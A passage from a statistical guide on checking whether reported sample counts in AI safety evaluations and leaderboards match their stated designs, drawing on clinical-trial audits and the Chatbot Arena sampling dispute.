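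Repeated runs of the same prompt are another kind of cluster. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.90 and the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. This calculation applies to the content of the answers, but a count test would use the 120 prompts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the same formula for repeated judgments by a language model, which matters if a model assigned the category labels.

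Clustering can also make the counts vary less. If every red-teamer makes five attacks on each model, the split is always exactly even, so there is no variation to test.

### Where to set the threshold

Experimenters use different thresholds. The browser extension described in *Frequently Asked Questions* flagged any p-value below 0.01, twenty times Microsoft's threshold of 0.0005. The choice often makes little difference in online experiments. Microsoft notes that real mismatches usually give p-values far below its threshold, as one would expect with so many users. An audit of a few hundred or a few thousand prompts will produce more borderline results. The corrected p-value of 0.0004 in the 4,000-prompt example falls just below the stricter threshold, and the 0.003 in the language example falls below only the lenient one.

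The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of tests. A long system card might allow 20 independent count tests. If every draw was sound, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 18% at a threshold of 0.01 and about 1% at 0.0005. For an auditor who ran 100 tests across several developers, those chances would be about 63% and 5%.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall risk by the number of tests. An overall risk of 1% spread over 20 tests gives a threshold of 0.0005 for each, so Microsoft's figure would suit an audit of about that size. Holm's method, which *Who Gets Named* uses, keeps the overall risk within the same limit and misses fewer real mismatches. It compares the smallest p-value with the overall risk divided by 20, the next smallest with the risk divided by 19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above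 its threshold.

The auditor also has to count the tests they would have run if the numbers had looked different. Prompts can usually be grouped by category, language, length, source or date, and an auditor who tries all five groupings and reports the worst result has run five tests. For the invented lab with 60 biological weapons prompts instead of 100, testing that category alone gives a p-value of about 0.000025, much smaller than the 0.0004 for the whole table. The auditor can report the smaller value if they decided beforehand to test biological weapons. If they picked the category because it had the largest gap, they should multiply the p-value by four, the number of categories, which gives about 0.0001.

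A strict threshold makes the test miss more real mismatches. It may still be the right choice for an outsider, because a false alarm would publicly cast doubt on a lab's honesty or competence. One compromise is to ask the lab about results with p-values between 0.0005 and 0.01, and to publish only those below 0.0005.

### How many items the test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it flags a mismatch of a given size. Liu notes that experimenters commonly plan for 80% or 90% power. The calculation is short when the design should divide items equally between two groups.

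The observed share of items in the first group has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the total number of items. At a threshold of 0.0005, the test flags a share more than 3.48 standard errors from one half. If the true share sat exactly on that boundary, the test would catch it only half the time. For 80% power it must lie a further 0.84 standard errors out. The smallest shift $\delta$ that the test catches with 80% probability is therefore

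$$\delta = (3.48 + 0.84)\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \frac{4.67}{\delta^2}$$

A threshold of 0.01 replaces 3.48 with 2.58 and 4.67 with 2.92.

| True split | Shift | Items needed at 0.01 | Items needed at 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 10 points | about 290 | about 470 |
| 55/45 | 5 points | about 1,170 | about 1,870 |
| 52/48 | 2 points | about 7,300 | about 11,700 |

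Halving the shift to be detected quadruples the number of items needed, and moving from the lenient threshold to the strict one adds about 60%. These figures assume independent items, so an auditor must multiply them by the design effect if the items come in clusters. Sampling from a finite frame reduces the number needed. With a frame of 4,000 items in two equal categories, an auditor needs about 1,270 items instead of 1,870 to detect a five-point shift.

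Anthropic's September system card gives a rough idea of the sizes that labs work with. The sets with known sizes ranged from 40 scenarios to 1,804 attacks. None left a count to chance, so the detection limits given here are for hypothetical even two-way splits of the same sizes, tested at the strict threshold. With 112 items, the size of the computer use test, the smallest shift the test would reliably catch is about 20 percentage points, which is a 70/30 split. With 300 items it is about 12 points, with 1,350 about 6, and with 1,804 about 5. With roughly 100,000 items, the size of OpenAI's sample of public conversations, it is about 0.7 points.

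Most evaluations on that card are therefore too small for the test to catch any but large distortions. Whether a smaller distortion matters depends on how much the attack success rate differs between categories. Suppose a set of 300 prompts should be half easy and half hard for the model to handle safely, and attacks succeed on 3% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half. The correct overall attack success rate is 16.5%. If a faulty draw moves 12 points from the hard half to the easy half, the rate falls to about 13.3%, and the count test would miss a shift of that size about a fifth of the time or slightly more. Smaller shifts would bias the rate less, and the test would usually miss them. The bias of about 3 points in this example is roughly as large as the ordinary 95% margin of error, which is about 4 points and which a careful lab would already report.

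A test of more than two categories has somewhat less power to detect a change in just one of them. Suppose the invented lab's procedure really selected 6% biological weapons prompts instead of 10%, with the other shares as in its published table. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, the four-category test at the strict threshold would detect this only about 60% of the time. It would need about 1,300 prompts to reach 80%, while a test of biological weapons alone would reach about 80% with 1,000. An auditor who has one category in mind from the start is therefore more likely to detect a mismatch by testing that category separately.

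The auditor should do these power calculations before looking at the counts, using the smallest shift that would change the evaluation's conclusions. Liu describes calculating power afterwards from the observed effect as controversial. That approach treats a noisy observed gap as the true one. If a test has only 10% power to detect any shift of interest, passing it is almost no evidence against such a shift. The audit report should therefore give the power next to the p-value.

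### Counts that are too even

Chance makes counts uneven, so a table can also match its targets too well. Suppose a lab says that it assigned 1,000 items independently to four equally likely categories, and it reports exactly 250 in each. The probability of that table is

$$\frac{1000!}{(250!)^4}\times\frac{1}{4^{1000}} \approx \frac{1}{31{,}000}$$

Filling quotas of 250 would have been certain to produce the same table. The result is about 31,000 times as probable under quotas as under independent assignment, so quotas are a much better explanation unless the auditor had strong reasons to rule them out. Auditors of clinical trials have applied similar reasoning to equal group sizes.

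To test for near matches as well, the auditor uses the lower end of the chi-square distribution to find how often a sound design would produce a statistic this small or smaller. Counts of 252, 251, 249 and 248 give a statistic of 0.04. The probability of 0.04 or less is about 0.0021 under the chi-square approximation and about 0.0025 when the exact probabilities are added up. The approximation fails for a perfect match, to which it assigns a probability of zero. *Zero-disparity Distribution Synthesis* (2025) gives a fast way to calculate the exact distribution when the expected counts are all equal.

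The finite-frame correction matters more here because drawing without replacement produces more even counts. A random draw of 1,000 from the frame of 4,000 would give exactly 250 per category about once in 20,000 draws, compared with once in 31,000 for independent assignment. Suppose a lab draws 2,000 of the 4,000 and gets 505, 502, 497 and 496. Without the correction, the p-value for being too even is about 0.009, so an auditor using a threshold of 0.01 would flag the table. The correction roughly doubles the statistic and raises the p-value to 0.025.

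A tie between two groups is much weaker evidence. In 2,000 coin tosses, an exact 1,000 to 1,000 split happens about 1.8% of the time, and the probability of a tie doesn't fall below 0.0005 until about 2.5 million tosses. Several ties in one report can together be strong evidence if the splits were independent.

Before drawing any conclusion from equal counts, the auditor should check whether the lab rounded them. A table with 250 in every row may only mean that someone reported the numbers to the nearest 50. The most likely alternative is that the lab used quotas and described the result as a random sample, which is probably just loose wording.

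### Samples that keep growing

A published report gives the auditor one set of counts, so one test is enough. But some samples keep growing. A lab might sample traffic all year and publish running totals every month, or an evaluator inside the company might watch a red-team split as it fills up. Repeating an ordinary chi-square test on the running total is a mistake, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

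Michael Lindon of Netflix and Alan Malek of DeepMind measured the problem in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* by simulating sound experiments and checking each one repeatedly at a threshold of 0.05. The chi-square test wrongly rejected 654 of them at some point, while their proposed sequential test rejected 37.

The test compares two predictions of which group each new item will join. The first comes from the stated design, which gives group $i$ a fixed probability $\theta_i$. The second comes from an alternative in which the probabilities start out uncertain and are updated using the counts so far. After each item, the auditor takes the alternative's probability for the group the item joined, divides it by the design's probability for that group, and multiplies the running result by this ratio. The running result is a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the alternative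 has predicted the data than the design has.

With two groups and a 50/50 design, the next item joins group A with probability $(a+1)/(n+2)$ under the simplest alternative, where $a$ of the first $n$ items joined A. If the first five items all join A, their probabilities under this alternative are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. Dividing each by 1/2, the probability under the design, gives 1, 4/3, 3/2, 8/5 and 5/3. The product of these ratios is the Bayes factor, 5.3. If the first eight items all join A, the Bayes factor is 28.

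For any number of groups, the product simplifies to

$$O_n = \frac{B(\alpha + S)}{B(\alpha)}\prod_i \theta_i^{-S_i}$$

Here $S_i$ is the number of items in group $i$ so far, $B$ is the multivariate beta function, and the numbers $\alpha_i$ set the prior on the group probabilities under the alternative hypothesis. Setting them all to 1 makes every set of probabilities equally plausible at the start. The formula uses only the running totals, so an auditor can apply it to monthly figures without knowing the order in which the items arrived.

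The auditor may check the Bayes factor $O_n$ at any time because it behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the design is true, each item joins group $i$ with probability $\theta_i$, and the Bayes factor is then multiplied by the probability the alternative gave that group, divided by $\theta_i$. The average multiplier is the sum over the groups of $\theta_i$ times this ratio. The $\theta_i$ cancel, leaving the sum of the alternative's probabilities, which is 1, so the Bayes factor stays the same on average. A gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. Ville's inequality generalises this result. An auditor who raises an alarm the first time $O_n$ reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they look and whenever they stop. For a threshold of 0.0005, the Bayes factor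 must reach 2,000.

Dividing 1 by the highest Bayes factor reached so far gives a sequential p-value. Lindon and Malek illustrate this with three groups that have design shares of 10%, 40% and 50% but true shares of 10%, 30% and 60%. In their single simulated run, the p-value falls below 0.05 at the 144th item and stays there, though other runs would be faster or slower. They also prove that the logarithm of the Bayes factor grows in the long run at a steady rate per item, about 0.023 for these shares. At that rate, the Bayes factor would take about 130 items to reach 20, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, and estimating the true shares under the alternative hypothesis takes some additional items.

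Being able to look at the data at any time makes the test less sensitive. Suppose a red-team split stands at 1,090 to 910 after 2,000 independent conversations. A single chi-square test gives 16.2 and a p-value of about 0.00006. With the flat starting view, the Bayes factor is about 93, which corresponds to a sequential p-value of about 0.011. The flat view gives much of its weight to extreme splits such as 90/10, which are unlikely in practice. The paper suggests concentrating the starting view around the design when the auditor expects small departures. Setting both $\alpha_i$ to 65 raises the Bayes factor to about 500 and lowers the p-value to 0.002, which is still much weaker evidence than the single test gives. The auditor must choose the $\alpha_i$ before seeing the data.

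Medical researchers face the same trade-off. Quantities with this fair-game property are called e-values, and *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that tests built from them are formally equivalent to established methods for trials whose design changes partway through. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) reanalyses a comparison of two treatments with 100 patients each, in which 7% died on one treatment and 1% on the other. The e-value peaked at about 15.3, below the 40 required by the chosen threshold of 0.025.

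If the lab publishes on a known schedule, the auditor can do better by planning the tests in advance. Liu describes group sequential tests, which apply an ordinary test at each planned check but with a stricter threshold. For four quarterly reports, the simplest version divides 0.0005 by four and tests each running total at 0.000125. The split of 1,090 to 910 would still fail at that level. More refined versions divide the 0.0005 unevenly, for instance by keeping most of it for the last report, when the sample is largest.

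When a sample is very large and keeps growing, the test also starts to detect deviations too small to matter. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how eBay dealt with this in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*. They compared methods on 519 long-running experiments with an average of 29 daily checks each, and counted a mismatch as real if the two groups differed by more than 1%. The chi-square test at the 0.01 level raised 719 false alerts and 285 correct ones, so 28% of its alerts were correct. eBay's sequential test, which checks for a shift above a set tolerance, raised 16 false alerts and 282 correct ones, so 95% were correct. Each method caught just under half of the mismatches counted as real.

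At the 0.01 level, chance should account for only about 145 of those 719 false alerts, since about 14,500 of the daily checks had no mismatch by eBay's definition. Most of the rest were probably real imbalances of less than 1%, which Nie and colleagues say are common at eBay and not worth investigating. An auditor could get similar alerts from a lab's traffic sample. With a million sampled conversations, a split that should be 50/50 but is really 50.3/49.7 would usually fail the test at 0.0005, although a difference that small would hardly move any safety score. The auditor should therefore set a tolerance in advance, such as one percentage point, and test whether the shift exceeds it. At 1,000 prompts this makes little difference, because any shift large enough for the test to flag is well above one point.

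## What earlier audits of reported group sizes found

Medical researchers have already tested the group sizes reported in clinical trials they did not run. They can do this because a trial report usually gives the number of patients in each group and the method of assigning them.

### Trials with too many equal groups

Raison, Giona and colleagues (2024), in *Quality in clinical research*, examined surgical trials presented as posters at nine international conferences between 2012 and 2017. They looked for trials that used simple randomisation, which is like tossing a separate coin to assign each patient. Coin tosses rarely split exactly evenly, so only a few such trials should have equal groups.

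The team spent much of its effort finding out how each trial had randomised its patients. It questioned authors at the conferences, emailed those it had missed, and searched later publications when nobody replied. Of 504 trials, 345 met the criteria for inclusion. The team identified the method for 241 of these but not the other 104. Authors reported using simple randomisation in 148 trials, which had 26,510 patients in total.

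Raison and colleagues called a trial balanced if its groups differed by no more than one patient. They simulated simple randomisation 10,000 times for each trial. On average, 14 of the 148 simulated trials were balanced, compared with 90 of the real ones.

The reported p-value is less than 0.0001, the lowest that 10,000 simulations can show. The real value is much smaller, because the number of balanced trials would typically vary by only three or four by chance, and 90 is more than 20 standard deviations above the predicted number. The excess also appeared in every subgroup examined. Among trials at a single hospital or clinic, 80 of 123 were balanced, compared with 12 predicted by the simulations. Among trials at several centres, 10 of 25 were balanced, compared with 2 predicted. Industry sponsorship made little difference.

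By a rough calculation, about 84 of the 148 trials must have departed from the stated method to produce 90 balanced trials. This assumes that those 84 used a procedure that forces balance, and that the rest tossed coins and had the average 9.5% chance of coming out balanced. If the trials that departed used procedures that only sometimes gave equal groups, the number is higher.

Those procedures may have included the flawed methods that many authors described in the conversations, such as letting patients choose their group or alternating between techniques. Some did not know how their trial had assigned patients, and two admitted that they had not randomised at all.

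Because these admissions were off the record, Raison and colleagues have not released the data for individual trials, so nobody else can check how they classified each one. They also acknowledge that posters may include more weak trials than journals do. They relied on trial authors to describe the design, though by this account those authors often misunderstood it. Some may have said "simple" when they had used a good method with another name.

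The most likely such method is block randomisation. A trial might shuffle its assignments in blocks of four, with two patients in each block going to each group. The groups then never differ by more than two patients, and they are equal whenever the last block is full. Only the description of such a trial would be wrong, and the trial itself would be sound. A lab makes the same mistake if it fills quotas but reports a random sample.

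Nursing trials show a similar pattern. In the editorial *Perils of Precisely Equal Group Size in Randomised Controlled Trials*, Gray, Bressington and colleagues (2025) recall reviewing 148 trials from nursing journals (the matching total is a coincidence). Group sizes were exactly equal in 100 of them, and most of those trials used simple randomisation. The editorial doesn't calculate how many equal splits to expect, so it is weaker evidence than the surgical audit. But it puts the share of nursing trials that use block randomisation at about 22%. If that share of the 148 trials used it and all of them had equal groups, block randomisation would explain only about 33 of the 100.

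Gray and colleagues also looked at a recent trial of relaxation exercises for 66 people caring for relatives and others in palliative care. The trial report describes a computerised coin toss and gives 33 people in each group. Sixty-six coin tosses produce that split about one time in ten. According to the editorial, the software had generated a list with 33 places for each group, so the groups were certain to be equal.

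A fixed list like this can still bias recruitment if staff can see earlier assignments. In the editorial's example, 25 of the first 40 participants have gone to the control group. That leaves 8 control places and 18 treatment places, so the next person has a 69% chance of getting the treatment. Staff who work this out may, perhaps unconsciously, recruit someone they expect to do well on the treatment. Similarly, a red-team coordinator who knows which model is due next could steer weaker attackers towards it.

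The 33/33 split also shows why Raison and colleagues needed so many trials. A coin toss would produce an exact tie at that size about one time in ten, so a tie in a single report proves nothing. But if a lab published ten independent splits of about that size, all supposedly made by coin toss, the probability of six or more exact ties would be about 0.00015, which is below even Microsoft's threshold of 0.0005. An auditor who pools splits from several of a lab's reports can therefore find a problem that no single report would reveal. The pooled result would not identify the faulty splits, because some ties would occur by chance. Raison and colleagues likewise conclude that it is very unlikely that randomisation happened as reported in *all* 148 trials, without accusing any individual trial.

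### Screening trials by their patients

An assignment procedure affects more than group sizes. Randomisation should also make the groups similar, but not too similar, in baseline variables, which researchers measure before treatment, such as age and weight. In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), John Carlisle used these variables to screen 5,087 trials from eight medical journals. An auditor of a red-team split could make the same comparison using the length or date of the conversations each model received.

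Carlisle calculated a p-value for the difference between the groups on each of 29,789 variables, then combined these into one p-value per trial. If every trial had randomised properly and the method's assumptions held, the combined values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 10% would be below 0.05 or above 0.95, where the groups are suspiciously similar or different. The actual share was 15.2% among trials that journals had not retracted and 43% among the 72 that they had.

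So the method's results are related to whether trials are bad, but they are a poor guide to whether any one trial is. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, Carlisle flagged 90 trials, but journals had retracted only 8 of them. The same threshold missed the other 64 retracted trials. Journals retracted some trials over ethical approval, which baseline data would not necessarily reveal, and some unretracted trials may also be unsound. For 43 unretracted trials, the probability was below 1 in 10¹⁵. Data that extreme cannot be correct, but a printing error can produce them as easily as fraud can, for instance if a table labels standard errors as standard deviations.

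Carlisle himself listed several innocent causes, and the statistician Stephen Senn developed the argument in *Fishing for fakes with Fisher*. Senn points out that Carlisle's way of combining p-values assumes that the variables are independent, but taller patients, for example, also tend to be heavier. Such correlations affect the combined result much as clustered attacks affect a count test. If the test scores for ten variables have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the combined score is about 1.7 times too large, and a reported p-value of 0.001 should be about 0.03.

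Senn also objects that few trials use completely simple randomisation. Many drug companies randomise in blocks within each hospital, and some public bodies use minimisation, which assigns each new patient so as to keep the groups alike. Both methods can make groups more similar than Carlisle's calculation predicts, and Carlisle could not correct for this without data on individual patients.

The last objection is that published trials may have unusual baseline data even if every trial randomised properly. A chance imbalance at the start can help a treatment look effective, and journals prefer positive results. An auditor who pools lab reports has the same problem, because the lab decides which evaluations to publish.

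Carlisle largely agreed. In a reply below Senn's article, he wrote that when chance is a poor explanation, the default should be to suspect a fault in the model. He said he had been testing how well the method performed, and that most of the mismatch between the trials and the method probably came from its assumptions. But he noted that the mismatch was greater for the retracted trials.

Carlisle had used his method only on continuous variables, such as height. Other people then applied it to yes/no variables, such as whether a patient has diabetes, and got much worse results. *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (Tausk, 2022) explains why the difference matters. Fisher's exact test, the usual choice for small yes/no tables, adds up the probabilities of all tables no more likely than the observed one, as other exact tests do. The p-value is therefore exactly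 1 if the observed table is the most likely. With 100 patients in each group and a condition that affects 5% of people, this happens in about 38% of sound comparisons.

An auditor looking for groups that are too similar might subtract the p-value from 1, get zero, and treat a very ordinary table as overwhelming evidence. This happens because the subtraction leaves out the observed table's probability. Tausk's correction includes it by adding up the probabilities of all tables at least as likely as the observed one.

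The correction can change the conclusion. One blogger had publicly alleged fraud in a trial based on 22 yes/no variables, roughly estimating the probability at 1 in 100,000 and speculating about odds in the trillions. Tausk's calculation gave about 1 in 500. Five of the 22 variables were possible values of a single variable, the patient's main diagnosis. After treating them as one variable and adding eight continuous variables that the blogger had left out, Tausk got about 1 in 13. For two other trials, p-values of 0.00003 and 0.000000008 rose to 0.017 and 0.0024.

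Harm categories in a safety evaluation are this kind of data. A prompt either concerns biological weapons or doesn't, and each prompt usually has one category.

Bolland, Avenell and Grey (2025) show in *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* how much the choice of test can matter when counts are small. They reanalysed 167 trials from four journals on spine surgery and related research. Levayer and colleagues, who had collected the data, concluded that there was no sign of widespread fraud or faulty assignment. But they had used chi-square tests throughout, and about a third of the variables had expected counts too small for those tests.

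In one trial with 30 patients, the chi-square tests gave a combined value of 0.996, high enough that the groups would count as too similar. A test better suited to small counts gave 0.92, which Levayer and colleagues found reassuring. Bolland and colleagues were less reassured because 10 of the trial's 11 separate p-values lay between 0.49 and 0.85 and should have been much more spread out. The combined value did not reflect this because it mainly responds to p-values near 0 or 1.

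They also pooled the trials with two groups and compared the number of patients with each characteristic. Differences of one or two patients between the groups were 20–25% more common than expected from simulated randomisation. This pattern is similar to the surgical result but weaker, and block randomisation or minimisation might explain some of the excess.

Bolland and colleagues also found that the counts for 51 of 929 variables did not add up to the number of patients. One trial had nine smokers and 38 non-smokers but only 43 participants. The team tried to recalculate 522 of the reported p-values, and for a third of them no standard test gave the published figure. Levayer and colleagues may have introduced some of these errors when they copied the data, since nobody checked the original papers for the reanalysis.

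Bolland and colleagues argue that published data can reveal errors, impossible values and patterns that don't fit randomisation, but that only an investigation can find what caused them. They therefore reject both the suggestion of fraud and the earlier assurance that the trials were genuine. They also make no claim about any single trial, because they found the patterns across the trials as a group.

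### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The nearest equivalent in AI concerns a public leaderboard, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site calls this a battle and ranks models from the votes. Developers advertise their positions. The leaderboard measures people's preferences rather than model safety, but it raises the same question of whether an organisation drew its sample as it said.

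*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) compared how often the site showed different developers' models. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear less often than its competitors.

The team had data on about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most came from the site's public releases, and some from data it had shared with Cohere. The team also used old versions of the leaderboard, which list the number of battles per model. But the released data left out unreleased models, which developers were testing under code names, and revealed little about current sampling. So the team wrote a script that visited the site between January and March 2025 and recorded 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. The script asked each model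 who had made it. This identified many of the code-named models and kept the study from affecting the rankings, because the site discards votes when a model reveals its identity.

For each developer, Singh and colleagues report the highest share of a day's battles that any one of its models reached, using only days with at least 100 recorded battles.

| Developer | Model | Battles that day | Share |
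|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma (unreleased) | 52 of 152 | 34.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34.0% |
| xAI | anonymous-test (unreleased) | 22 of 100 | 22.0% |
| Meta | gaia (unreleased) | 27 of 151 | 17.9% |
| Allen AI | Tulu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | margherita-plain (unreleased) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

If the site had chosen evenly among 60 models, each would have appeared in about 3.3% of battles, since every battle has two models. Chance can't explain a share of 34%, but it does exaggerate the differences between developers, because the table uses each developer's best day. A model with a constant 10% chance of appearing in each battle would probably reach a share of about 16% on its best day out of 60. A developer with many models also has more chances of a high figure, and the script recorded 25 models from Google and one from Reka. Comparing average shares over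 the whole period would have been fairer.

The rates matter to developers because each battle gives them a real user's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. The researchers also trained a small model on different mixtures of data, and raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on 500 prompts taken from the site. Arena replied that this result is weak evidence about the live leaderboard because the prompt set is fixed and uses an AI judge.

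The script also found 27 unreleased models from Meta in the weeks before the company released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A developer that tests many versions can release the one with the best score, which will partly reflect luck. The totals are uncertain because the team relied on the models' own answers about who made them and could not match 14 models to a developer. The abstract of the later NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 models only to "one provider".

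The two sides disagree about how much this private testing raises a score. Arena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The formula that Singh and colleagues use gives about 18 points for 50 identical versions, and 56 points if the versions typically differ in quality by 20 points. Arena regards that extra gain as legitimate because the developer has found a better model.

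### Which policy the counts should match

Arena replied that it openly samples the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors want to use them. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025), a post on the platform's site, says the same and adds that new models are also sampled more often. If that was the stated design, it should produce high sampling rates for leading and new models, and a test against equal shares uses the wrong expected counts.

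Singh and colleagues describe the stated design differently, and their own descriptions vary. In their introduction, they write that the site promised in a December 2024 policy to sample models at a consistent rate. In an appendix, they write that the site's policy gives higher weights to new models and to the ten highest-ranked models. GPT-4.5 reached a 34% share on 28 February 2025, one day after the date in its name. That share clearly breaches the policy described in the introduction, but it might be allowed under the one described in the appendix because the model was new.

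The site's earlier public policy doesn't settle the matter. The version that LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, published in March 2024 and updated that May gives no sampling rates. A different design appears in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper in which Chiang and colleagues introduced the site. They proposed choosing each pair of models according to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about which is better:

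$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n_a+1}}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of votes for pair $a$ so far, and $\sigma_a^2$ is the estimated variance of its results. With equal variances, the rule picks a pair with 100 votes about 1,000 times as often as a pair with 10,000. Singh and colleagues want the site to adopt this rule and say they saw no evidence that it had done so.

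This rule would also favour new models, which have few votes, so a high rate for a new model can't show whether the site followed the rule or its own stated preference for new and leading models. The informative cases are established models with many votes, because only the preference takes rank into account.

A comparison between two new models is harder for the platform to explain. On 19 March 2025, Meta's unreleased gaia appeared in 27 of the 151 recorded battles, while Allen AI's OLMo 2 32B, whose name dates it to that month, appeared in 5. If the two models were equally likely to be selected, the probability of a gap at least this wide would be about 0.0001. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because anyone searching a table of dozens of models can find a pair with a wide gap. The platform could also reply that it favours strong models as well as new ones. It published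 no weights for either preference, so nobody can calculate how many battles OLMo should have had.

The 2024 text partly supports each side on private testing. Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy, but the text plainly allows developers to test unreleased models anonymously, see the results privately and withdraw. It doesn't say that a developer may test many versions at once. Arena said it would add this explicitly, which suggests that the earlier text was unclear. Arena denied favouring large companies and said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

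Some of the disagreement was about which models count as open. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave 40.9% for open models. Singh and colleagues put models with published weights but restricted use in a separate category, at 29.7%. Adding that to their 8.9% for fully open-source models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. The two figures may still measure different things, because LMArena's post describes its 41% as the share of *battles* involving an open model, while the paper divides up the data that models received.

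The clearest mismatch was between the models Arena listed as retired and the models it had nearly stopped showing. The site's code named 47 models as retired, but according to Singh and colleagues, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer between early March and late April 2025. Because the list was explicit, this mismatch was much harder to dispute than one with a sampling policy that gave no numbers. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

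LMArena has since done so, and has changed other rules. In a 2025 version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which it has now replaced, it introduced a public list of retired models from 15 June, promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July, and said that every developer may test several versions of a model before release.

Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps the list and the permission. If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, the site marks the model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. The original plan was to do this only when more than ten models had been in testing at once. The newer policy makes a weaker promise about data, offering only "a fraction" of what the site collects.

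The 2026 policy also finally describes how Arena samples public models. Their chances of being selected are "typically uniform", with adjustments such as more battles for new or leading models. Arena adds that it reweights the votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores. But reweighting can't equalise the number of prompts that developers receive or correct for a developer choosing its luckiest version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which is undated and apparently later, still allows adjustments but no longer mentions new or leading models as examples. Neither document gives the size of an adjustment, so an auditor still has no expected count for any model.

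Two other clauses are precise enough to check. The first requires every battle to include at least one public model, so a single battle between two unreleased models would break it. The second requires at least 20% of battles to be between public models only. A random sample of 5,864 battles, the size of the 2025 collection, should therefore contain about 1,173 or more of these, and a count below about 1,070 would be too low to attribute to chance at the 0.0005 threshold.

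## What a mismatch or a match lets an auditor conclude

A count that far below its floor would almost rule out chance, but it would not rule out any other explanation. Most of the others are mundane, and an auditor can eliminate several before writing to anyone.

### From a flag to a cause

The auditor should first check whether they have misread the design. The expected counts come from the lab's written description and the documentation of the frame, and either may be out of date. The invented lab's counts of 425, 310, 205 and 60 gave a chi-square statistic of 18.0. Suppose the lab actually drew from an earlier release of the pool, with shares of 41%, 32%, 20% and 7%. Against those shares, the statistic is only 2.4 and the p-value is about 0.49, so the test no longer shows a mismatch. The auditor should also check that they copied the table correctly and counted the units the lab randomised,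 such as people rather than attacks.

The advertised size of a benchmark can also mislead an auditor. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and recorded the number of questions reported, released and scored for each. One of them, SecBench, was reported to have 47,910 questions, but its creators released only 3,000, and only the 661 in English were scored. An auditor who used 47,910 as the sampling frame would think that almost 99% of the questions had gone missing.

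If the design is sound, the auditor looks for the stage at which items disappear. The invented lab drew its sample correctly, but its grader then lost 46 answers, and the loss was visible only in the counts by stage. Outsiders rarely get counts for every stage, but they often get two, such as the numbers of planned and scored attempts.

The next step is to test by stratum. According to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a mismatch that appears in only one segment of users very likely has a cause specific to that segment. The auditor can check this quickly by removing the stratum with the largest gap and testing the rest. Without its biological weapons prompts, the invented lab has 940 prompts, which should divide into about 418, 313 and 209. The statistic for the actual counts is 0.23, with a p-value of about 0.89, so the problem lies with the biological weapons prompts alone. This helps locate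 the fault but adds no new evidence that there is one, because the auditor chose the stratum for its gap.

When a report covers several models, the auditor should also check whether the same items are missing for all of them. If they are, the cause is probably the items or the software that runs them. If the missing items differ between models, each model's behaviour may be affecting which items are counted, and the scores become suspect.

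| Possible cause | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Timeouts | Losses among the longest tasks, with more for slower models |
| Broken environments | The same items missing for every model, often from one software project |
| Duplicate removal | The same items missing for every model, in categories with many near-copies |
| Filters on the answers | Losses that differ between models |
| Typing errors | One odd number, or rows that don't add up to the total |

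Filters on the answers can distort a score the most. In one task that Berriche and colleagues audited, the scoring code dropped any answer it couldn't parse. It could parse only two of the 1,000 answers from Google's Gemma-4, and both were correct, so the model scored 100%. Counting the other 998 as wrong would give 0.2%. A reader who saw the score beside the number of scored answers would have spotted the problem without any statistics.

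Several mismatches in one report may have a single cause, such as a grader that all the evaluations share. The auditor should look for a shared cause before treating the mismatches as separate faults.

The auditor writes to the developer only then, with a narrow question such as "What happened to the 40 missing biological weapons prompts?" Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, propose a format that would suit the reply. For each fault, the developer would record how it was found, which models and tests it affected, what the wrong numbers were, how much the correction changed them, and whether the fault was an old one or came from a repair. The last item comes from experience, since Li and colleagues found seven faults in their own code for auditing safety benchmarks and had introduced one of them while fixing another. An auditor who receives a corrected table should therefore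 test it again.

### How often a flag is right

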